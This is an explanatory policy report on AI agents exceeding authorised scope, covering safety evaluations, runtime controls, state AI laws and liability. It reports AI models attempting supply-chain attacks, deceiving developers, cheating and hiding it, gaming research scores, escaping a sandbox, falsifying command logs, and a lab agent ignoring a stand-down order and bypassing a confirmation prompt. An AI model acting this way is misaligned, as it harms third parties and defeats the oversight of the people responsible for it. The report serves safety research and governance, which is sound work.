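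AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that the target relies on. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra justified its actions by claiming that the attack was harmless or that nobody had prohibited it.

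Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement, but it doesn't prevent an attack if the agent can treat a vague answer as a yes.

OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be right, because office work is very different from a hacking test with the filters off. The 29.2 per cent therefore does not estimate how often Astra oversteps for customers, who have OpenAI's safeguards and rarely set it such tasks. Ability may also explain part of the increase, since a weaker model might fail to complete a long deception even if it tried. AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently. Those signs could have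 made it attack more freely because nothing real was at stake, or less freely because it might be in a test. AISI still thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

The test shows that good behaviour in an office setting may not carry over to other work. The security company Socket complains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement presented Astra as far better behaved and left out these findings, although OpenAI's more detailed system card included them.

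Other tests don't show steady improvement either. In July, AISI tested models for cheating, which it defines as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. Every model attempted to cheat at least some of the time, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also found that the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. In another AISI evaluation of Claude models, Mythos Preview actively continued an attempt at sabotage 7 per cent of the time, the older Opus 4.6 did so 3 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. A developer can evidently produce a better-behaved model, but customers cannot assume that its next model will also be an improvement.

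### What automated researchers achieved

Training might improve faster if agents did some of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception, prompt injection and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Their August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, was carried out largely at Anthropic.

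Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes and receive a score based on three to five public tests of the fault. For each test, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap training had closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero if any test showed no improvement. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

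The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who covered seven of the faults. That comparison favours the agents, because only they could try again after seeing their scores.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on simulated audits of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The successful method used only about 2,400 training examples.

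The ten faults did not include exceeding authorised scope. The nearest were power seeking, prompt injection and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). An agent can overstep without any of these, for instance by deleting invoices it was supposed to mark as paid. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also warn that harder failures may appear only during work that lasts for days, as the attack on Hugging Face did. The study is therefore good evidence that developers can train away a fault they can measure easily, but it doesn't show that agents in products now overstep less.

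A monitor also found the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer, for example by disguising a banned plan. The study reported no methods from the attempts the monitor caught. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry more about honest mistakes that nobody catches, which could give a developer false assurance that it had fixed a model.

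### Four limits on action

Training only makes an overstep less likely, so deployers also need limits that work when training fails. The most general is **least privilege**. The hypothetical firm's invoice agent needs to read the ledger and send email, so the firm gives it access only to those. The agent then can't access payroll, even if it misreads an instruction, takes a shortcut or follows hostile text in a customer's message.

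The main difficulty with this limit is finding out what the job requires, which Nandakumara gave as a reason organisations put it off. The limit can also fail because the access a job needs is enough to do harm. For example, an agent that can email customers about their debts can also email them something false. AISI ran into this problem in its July test, in which an agent deceived real people. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the systems in and out of scope, but AISI had also turned on live internet access so that agents could download tools. Nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use it. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK recommends blocking agents' internet access by default and granting it only when a task truly needs it.

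**Separate credentials** give an agent its own login instead of an employee's. Amazon's coding tool bypassed the two-person rule using an engineer's permissions, which it would not have had with its own login. Separate logins also let a company see in its records whether a person or an agent did something, and cut off the agent without locking out the person. But somebody has to issue, renew and cancel a login for every agent, and some companies have more than 500 agents. The arrangement fails if the agent can find other people's passwords, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

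**Backups and reversible defaults** limit the damage from mistakes. If the firm copies its ledger every night, a deletion loses at most a day's entries. The firm could also make the agent's delete command move files to a holding folder for 30 days, and delay outgoing payments until the next morning. These measures take storage and time, and staff have to practise restoring the data. In December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to keep tested backups and make sure they could isolate and recover compromised systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

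At least one backup should be stored where the agent's credentials cannot reach it, unlike PocketOS's backups. But restoring a backup cannot undo a sent email or a leaked file. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes that each outside service declare whether an action can be reversed, so that software can check this before the agent acts. The paper counts it as a failure if an agent chooses an irreversible action when a reversible one would have worked, even if both were allowed.

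**Requiring approval only for irreversible steps** saves people's attention for the actions that matter most. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 20 are irreversible, and each takes a minute to check. Checking them all would take almost 17 hours, while checking only the irreversible ones would take 20 minutes. People will probably also read more carefully when they see fewer prompts, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught less as the prompts accumulated. But somebody has to decide in advance which steps are irreversible, and a harmful action wrongly classed as reversible will go through unchecked. The person approving a payment also needs to see the actual amount and recipient, because the agent's description may be wrong.

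More capable models may get past barriers that stopped earlier ones. OpenAI found that Astra could break out of a web browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain hostile code. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a test AISI published on 1 December, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had told the models to break in, so the test measured ability, not inclination. It had also disabled their safeguards, provided no security staff to respond, and accidentally misconfigured the network in a way that helped them.

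A model that oversteps less often could still do more damage if the deployer's barriers stop a smaller share of its attempts. Suppose an older model attempts 100 unsanctioned actions and the barriers stop 95 per cent of them, so five succeed. If a newer model attempts only 50 but the same barriers stop 80 per cent, ten succeed.

### When each step is allowed but the sequence is not

Permissions usually apply to one kind of action at a time, but some violations combine several permitted actions. Suppose a firm's invoice agent has to read customers' bank details and email customers. Those two permissions are enough for it to leak the details, and the firm cannot remove either one without stopping the agent's work.

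Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose checking each action against everything the agent has already done. They define a policy *j* as a function:

π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, including details such as its registered purpose and owner. P_i is its path, the steps it has completed up to step i, with their inputs and outputs. s* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that taking s* would violate policy j. The function is deterministic, so an auditor who enters the same information always gets the same answer.

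One of their policies is designed to prevent leaks. An organisation labels its data by sensitivity, say from 0 to 4. When an agent proposes to send something outside the organisation, the policy scores the action by dividing the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed by the maximum level, here 4. If the agent has read only a public price list, labelled 0, sending an email scores 0. If it has read bank details labelled 3, the same email scores 0.75. The organisation could block any action that scores above 0.5, or refer it to a person.

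Ordinary access control is a special case of this function that depends only on the agent and the type of action. It would return 0 for both emails, because the agent is allowed to send email. Kaptein and colleagues do not count an instruction in a prompt as a policy, because it cannot block an action.

If several policies apply, the chance that an action violates at least one of them is

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j)

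where the symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the policies are multiplied together. Scores of 0.75 and 0.2, for example, give 1 − (0.25 × 0.8) = 0.8. This treats the policies as independent, so two policies that respond to the same leak make it look more likely than it is. A system could keep v at zero by blocking everything, but then the agents would be useless. Kaptein and colleagues therefore want organisations to get as much useful work as possible while keeping expected violations below a chosen limit.

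The shared record matters when several agents work together. Suppose a bank uses one agent to advise on a confidential deal and another to trade shares, and must keep their information separate. If the first agent reads about the deal and then delegates a task to the second, the bank can detect the breach only from a record that covers both agents, because each may have stayed within its own permissions.

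Kaptein and colleagues propose a framework but report no experiments, and using it would take a lot of work because people would have to label the data and write the policies. The leak policy is also crude. Once the agent has read the bank details, anything it sends outside scores 0.75, even a harmless reminder. The check also has to be placed where the agent cannot avoid it, and Kaptein and colleagues concede that an agent able to write and run code might bypass it.

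### Proof before irreversible actions

A record of the agent's past actions does not establish facts about the outside world. If the invoice agent is about to refund a customer who says he returned the goods, that record cannot show whether the goods arrived. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes requiring proof from independent records before an agent can take such an action. It compares this to prescribing a controlled drug, which requires a valid licence and a check for drug interactions, however good the doctor's reasoning is.

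For a refund, the process might work like this:

1. The agent tells a central checkpoint that it wants to refund the customer, and the checkpoint issues a unique number for the request.
2. The agent asks the warehouse system to confirm the return and the accounts system to confirm the original payment.
3. Each system signs its confirmation with a digital key that the agent does not have, and includes the request number and an expiry time.
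4. The checkpoint verifies the signatures and applies a fixed rule. It either makes the refund or refuses, and it records the decision.

The agent has no credentials for making refunds, so it cannot skip the checkpoint. The request number prevents it from reusing evidence from an earlier refund. If a confirmation is missing or out of date, the checkpoint blocks the refund. A similar rule requiring proof of a recent backup stored elsewhere before any deletion might have saved PocketOS's database.

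Salfeld-Nebgen has built a working prototype but acknowledges several weaknesses in the design. A signature proves where a confirmation came from, but the confirmation may still be false, or the facts may change before it expires. An agent could also pursue a harmful goal through steps that each pass the checks, or request a permitted action that its user never wanted. Collecting the evidence takes time, so the method suits large payments and software releases much better than routine work.

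### The agent that installed 107 components

An incident at a University of Cincinnati laboratory shows what can happen when most of these limits are missing. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, an April 2026 preprint by Cuadros and Maiga, reconstructs the incident from system logs. The laboratory used six agents for its research. The main agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, could run any command, and another, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work.

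The head of the laboratory asked both agents about a new software tool. The main agent recommended installing it immediately, but the reviewing agent objected that nobody had examined its security or shown a clear need for it. The head agreed to wait. The reviewing agent then messaged the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

About six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. When he then asked for the day's insights, the main agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. He replied "continué", meaning that the agent should keep talking. It said it would proceed "with your approval" and began installing the tool without waiting for a reply. The table traces the incident from the earlier refusal and lists a limit that would have stopped each step.

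| Step | What happened | What would have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier refusal | The agent acknowledged the message, but was still able to install the tool | A rule blocking that installation |
| "Continué" | The agent treated an ambiguous word as approval | Approval that names the action, given through a separate channel |
| First attempt to install | The installer asked for confirmation and the attempt ended, so the agent tried again in a way that skipped the question | A confirmation that only a person can supply |
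| Second attempt | The agent installed 107 components and overwrote a registry, which removed the entries for its 17 original skills | A login without permission to install software. A backup would have made the registry easy to restore |
| Installation for the whole system | It succeeded | Separate permission for changes outside the project |
| Attempt to set up account access | It failed for a technical reason | A rule that only a person can grant access to new accounts |
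| Attempt to use administrator rights | Ordinary permissions blocked it | The existing limit worked |

After 12 minutes the head noticed and told the agent to stop, which it did. Until then, ordinary permissions at the last step were the only deliberate limit that had held. The agent had responded to each obstacle by trying something with wider effects, and it never had to get new approval. Least privilege would have ended the incident when the agent first tried to install software, unless it needed to do that for its normal work.

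The refusal failed because it was only one more piece of text for the model to take into account, alongside an instruction to "be resourceful before asking" and an enthusiastic thread about the tool. When questioned later, the agent wrote that the benefits were so high that they surely invalidated the order to stand down. Cuadros and Maiga rightly do not treat this explanation as reliable, since the agent had earlier described the incident as a technical failure caused by missing software. But the logs show that the agent acknowledged the refusal and installed the tool anyway.

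With an enforced rule, the model does not decide whether the refusal still applies. In Kaptein and colleagues' terms, the laboratory could have recorded the refusal in the shared record Σ, with a policy that returned 1 whenever an agent proposed to install the tool. In Kaul and colleagues' design, software combines the judgements of several authorities, and one authority's approval can never override another's denial. Either rule would have applied regardless of the thread and the ambiguous reply.

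Undoing the damage was harder than stopping the agent. The reviewing agent found and removed the system-wide installation about 18 hours later, but it missed the 107 components and the damaged registry, which a fuller examination found days afterwards. The laboratory could have restored its system sooner if it could have compared all its files with an earlier copy.

This is one case, and the lead author built the system and took part in the incident. Cuadros and Maiga partly accept that unsafe engineering is enough to explain the incident. The agent's guidelines conflicted with one another and did not cover installing software. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often agents ignore refusals, but the limits in the table would have worked whether the cause was the thread, the guidelines or the model.

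An enforced refusal needs maintenance too. If it blocks only one tool, the agent can install a similar one, but if it blocks all software, the agent may be unable to do legitimate work. Someone also has to be able to lift it when circumstances change. The laboratory could have blocked all installations by default and let a person approve particular ones, as long as the agent could not edit the list of approved software.

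## What disclosure rules, audits and liability would change

Other laboratories can learn from the Cincinnati incident because Cuadros and Maiga chose to write it up. Staying silent would not have broken any US state law on advanced AI. Those laws require some disclosure, and one also requires audits, but they apply to the companies that train the most powerful models and mostly concern outcomes far worse than a damaged registry.

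### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The three laws follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and in December 2026 only California's is fully in force. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a developer must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

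- Someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The risk must be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident such as an unsupervised cyberattack.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
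- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also makes some of a company's promises binding. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

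The table compares the three state laws with the part of the EU AI Act that covers the most capable general-purpose models. The New York details come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois details come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Time allowed for reporting an incident | Compulsory audit | Maximum penalty |
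| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
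| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | No | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalties in California and Illinois apply only to developers above the revenue threshold, although smaller developers of frontier models must report incidents too.

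The EU Act also has reporting rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The supplier normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, and the organisation using the system must tell the supplier immediately. Of the AI laws discussed here, only this one would put a duty on organisations that use AI systems. But an amending law postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

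In September 2026 California added two laws about AI evaluators. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for organisations that independently assess AI systems, according to the office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. These laws may improve the supply of auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. A draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That start date would have given the new profession time to grow, but the legislature dropped the audit requirement before passing the bill.

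There is no federal equivalent. An executive order President Trump signed in June created a voluntary government review of new models. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported in November that members of Congress were debating a bill to make developers submit their most powerful models to independent security audits. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, considers federal legislation unlikely soon and says the three states have in effect set the national standard.

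### A deleted database

Suppose the firm with the invoice agent is in California. The agent runs on a large developer's model and deletes the firm's customer database, which costs $80,000 to rebuild.

The firm doesn't have to report this under SB 53, because it has never trained a frontier model. The developer doesn't have to either, even if the firm complains to it, because nobody was hurt and the loss would have to be more than 12,500 times as large to count as catastrophic. Even a fault that deleted databases at thousands of firms might not qualify, since the damage has to arise from a single incident and the developer could argue that these were thousands of small ones. The laws of New York and Illinois use the same threshold, so they won't change this in January.

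A European firm would probably be in a similar position under the AI Act, because chasing invoices does not appear to be a high-risk use. It might still have to report the loss under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. The firm would have 72 hours to tell its national data protection authority, unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, and could be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of turnover if it didn't. But the report is about the people whose data was lost, so it need not name the model, and nobody has to pass it on to the developer or to other firms using the same agent.

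The firm could also sue the agent's supplier. It might recover some of its money, but software suppliers commonly cap their liability to customers, and other deployers would learn nothing from a private settlement.

### A break-in during a test

The attack on Hugging Face is much more serious, but it isn't clear that OpenAI had to report it under SB 53. No one has reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage, so only the provision on deception could require a report. Some of the agents tried to falsify records of their own commands, and many used a message board that OpenAI had not approved. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to beat a test, not to deceive the company, or that the deception did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. No court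 has decided what the provision means.

If the provision did apply, OpenAI had to report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it or risk a penalty of up to $1 million. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on 20 July, so the deadline would have been 4 August, or 23 July under the Illinois rule. It told the public on 21 July, so it would have met either deadline.

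A reporting deadline would therefore have done little about the delay that mattered, which came before OpenAI understood what was happening. If California's 15 days had run from the alert of 27 June, they would have ended on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in. The Illinois law may be slightly better here. Its 72 hours begin when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a developer might not be able to excuse itself by saying that no one had put the facts together. But in June OpenAI had no critical safety incident to report, only signs that one was becoming more likely.

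OpenAI has since proposed amending SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. Unlike a shorter deadline, this duty would address the failure that mattered in July.

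In Europe, OpenAI would report to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, with no billion-dollar minimum, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. The Commission did not gain the power to impose fines until three weeks after the attack.

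Neither California's law nor Illinois's requires the developer to tell the victim. An official who receives a report may forward it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the laws do not list the company whose servers the agents entered as a recipient. The same gap exists when the victim is a foreign government. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Even if that had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's government, not Australia's.

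### What nobody has to report

The biggest omission is near misses. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse injured no one and did no serious damage, so a nuclear law written like SB 53 would not have required anyone to report it. A similar law for spaceflight would not have covered the damaged O-rings on shuttle flights that returned safely. A developer can watch an AI model escape its test environment, stop it before it does harm, and not report it. The federal agencies' voluntary definition of a "control incident", which does not depend on harm, would cover some of these cases if a legislature adopted it.

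These laws also don't require deployers to report failures. PocketOS had no duty to describe its lost database, and the CIOs who told Harris Poll that an agent had harmed their business had no duty to report that harm. Most agents work for deployers, and a developer may learn how its agent fails only if a deployer complains. The outside firms that run tests for developers have no reporting duty either, although one firm was involved in both Anthropic's breaches and Meta's.

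The public may learn little even from incidents that are reported. California exempts the reports from its public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, with the incidents anonymised and combined. The summary may show how many incidents there were, but deployers probably won't be able to work out from it which agent to stop using.

### Two models from aviation

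On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly cleared the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has passed on such warnings since 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake can report it to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone in aviation. NASA's analysts can call for more details, then remove the person's name and add the report to a public database. They also alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards. The FAA does not use the report against the person who sent it. If that person unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty,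 though it may still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

The person who reports gets something valuable, and the regulator gives up only a penalty it would probably never have imposed, since it would not otherwise have heard about most of these mistakes. The reports don't reliably show how often mistakes happen, because people choose what to report. The collection of posts on X has the same weakness, but here analysts can question the person behind each report.

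An AI version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would need to send reports to a body that cannot sue or fine anyone. The American state laws are far from this. In Illinois, a developer's report goes directly to the attorney general, the only official who can bring a case under the law. An AI version would also need to decide whose identity to protect. Hiding the developer's name would be almost pointless because so few companies train frontier models, and it would deprive deployers of the information they most need. ASRS removes people's names but can keep the type of aircraft. An AI reporting system could likewise protect the employee and the deployer while naming the model and version.

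The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and can compel people to hand over evidence. Manufacturers help establish the facts because they know the machine best, but the board writes the analysis. It publishes its findings and recommendations. The FAA does not have to adopt the recommendations, but the government must formally respond to them. Victims cannot use the board's conclusions as evidence when they sue for damages, which gives companies somewhat less reason to fight the investigation.

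METR and Redwood Research did something similar after the Hugging Face break-in, but with OpenAI's permission. An AI board would need a legal right to enter, staff who could understand the systems, and authority to publish without the company's consent. It would also need logs that agents could not alter, much like the flight recorders built to survive a plane crash.

The United States has tried something like this for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, investigated major breaches and published some critical reports, but it could not compel companies to cooperate, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. An independent board needs a statute that makes it difficult to abolish.

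### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can also compel a company to hand over evidence. On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under two laws much older and broader than SB 53. Reuters calls it the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks.

Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

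Bonta says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents. International Business Times UK points out that these are losses of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted to his office, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The reports do not say how serious most of them were. According to KPBS, the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI objected that the suit seemed to single it out. It also pointed to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and disclosure procedure, and said it had cooperated with the attorney general and would continue to.

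No court has ruled on either claim yet. The nuisance claim is probably less predictable, because courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends beyond things like polluted rivers. California's courts held paint companies liable for lead paint in homes, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. Bonta will also have to persuade a judge that the danger affected the public at large and not just the companies whose systems the agents entered. The unfair competition claim may depend more on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time.

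The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted misleading statements or the people misled. The other remedies matter more. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge could enforce such an order, unlike OpenAI's promises to do the same.

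The suit covers one company, although Bonta told a conference in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices nationwide, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. That investigation may end without the agency accusing any company of wrongdoing.

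### Matching the measures to the causes of drift

The four mechanisms that Barkett and colleagues describe need different remedies. The table gives the measure that seems most likely to weaken each one.

| Mechanism | Measure | How it would help | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production pressure | Liability and large penalties | Rushing becomes more expensive | Managers who believe they are safe will not expect to pay |
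| False assurance from past success | Reports of near misses | A record of success would also show how often luck or a last-minute intervention prevented harm | Reports without a measure of use do not give a failure rate |
| Information that does not reach the right people | A confidential system like ASRS, open to deployers | One deployer's loss becomes a warning to the rest | Somebody has to read the reports and act on them |
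| Overseers who lose their independence | Audits and investigations that the developer does not control | Managers hear from someone who does not share their goals | Outsiders know the systems less well |

The penalties in the state laws are too small to deter a manager who weighs penalties against profits. At its 2025 revenue rate of $20 billion a year, OpenAI took in $1 million in less than half an hour. A European fine of 3 per cent of that annual revenue would be $600 million, which could change such a manager's decision if the Commission were likely to impose it.

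SB 53 can help counter production pressure because a developer that loosens its framework must publish its reasons, which lets outsiders see whether they concern safety or competitors. The published reasons would also help people compare successive policies, as Barkett and colleagues want. But the duty covers only the framework a company adopts to comply with the law. If thezvi is right that Anthropic keeps a separate framework as its real policy, the company could weaken that one without having to explain why.

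The state laws also try to get safety concerns to company leaders. In California, a large developer must let safety staff report dangers anonymously, update them monthly on its response, and share the reports with its directors every quarter. This could have helped a worried OpenAI employee in June, although a quarterly report would have reached the directors too late to prevent the July attack. The law's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices something strange would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

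### Whether the rules would work as intended

The Illinois audit could encourage people to confuse compliance with safety, as nuclear regulation did before Three Mile Island. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with one part of the law, which mainly means following a framework the developer wrote itself. A developer could promise very little in its framework and comply fully without becoming safer. The duty to report incidents is in another part of the law, so the auditor may examine incident reporting only indirectly, through the developer's commitments in the framework.

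But the Illinois auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. An auditor could test that authority, for instance by staging an unsanctioned action in a harmless environment and timing how long someone takes to stop the work. METR and Redwood probed OpenAI's monitoring and found gaps that a review of the paperwork would probably have missed.

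The auditor's independence is harder to secure. Illinois forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. It can also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. An auditor with only a handful of possible clients will be reluctant to offend one. The FAA came to trust Boeing too much on the 737 MAX even though Boeing wasn't paying it, so an auditor paid by the developer seems at least as likely to become too trusting.

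A state could reduce this dependence by choosing the auditor itself, perhaps from a registry like California's, and replacing the auditor every few years. It could pay for the audit with a levy on developers. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running its law, so the levy would not require a new kind of administrative system.

Liability can also penalise developers for being candid. KPBS reports that California drew on OpenAI's own disclosures in its complaint. Other developers' lawyers may now advise their clients to publish less and to write less down. OpenAI may already have felt this pressure, since it told the state about more losses of control than it had told the public. The reports do not explain the difference.

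A compromise could be modelled on ASRS. If a company promptly reported a near miss, the report could be inadmissible against it, but the underlying conduct could still be investigated by other means. A company that hid an incident would lose this protection and face a larger penalty. The protection would not cover serious harm to outsiders, just as it does not cover accidents in aviation, because Hugging Face should not lose its legal remedy when OpenAI files a report. Some companies would still escape penalties they deserved, but that seems acceptable in exchange for reports of near misses, about which the public currently learns almost nothing.

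The rules might also delay useful products, such as an agent that could save a hospital's staff an hour a day but has to wait for an audit. This objection is weak for the laws already passed, which do not require an auditor's approval before a release and impose their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, and Latham & Watkins expects that, until 2028, developers that already comply in California and New York will need only modest adjustments to comply with it.

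The objection is stronger against rules for deployers, because many deployers are small. If every firm had to report every overstep, the reports would overwhelm the agency, as false alarms do a company's security staff. A sensible rule would require a report only when an agent got past a technical barrier, caused a loss the firm could not reverse, or affected someone outside the firm. Even if each report took an hour, reporting 80 cases would take one employee two weeks.

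Legislators may also be too slow. Illinois will not require its first audit until 2028, while the attack on Hugging Face took two and a half days. On 4 September the legislators who wrote the three state laws asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a safety pact at once, with independent verification. They said AI was likely to advance faster than "the current speed of government action" (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). They did not want the pact to replace legislation.
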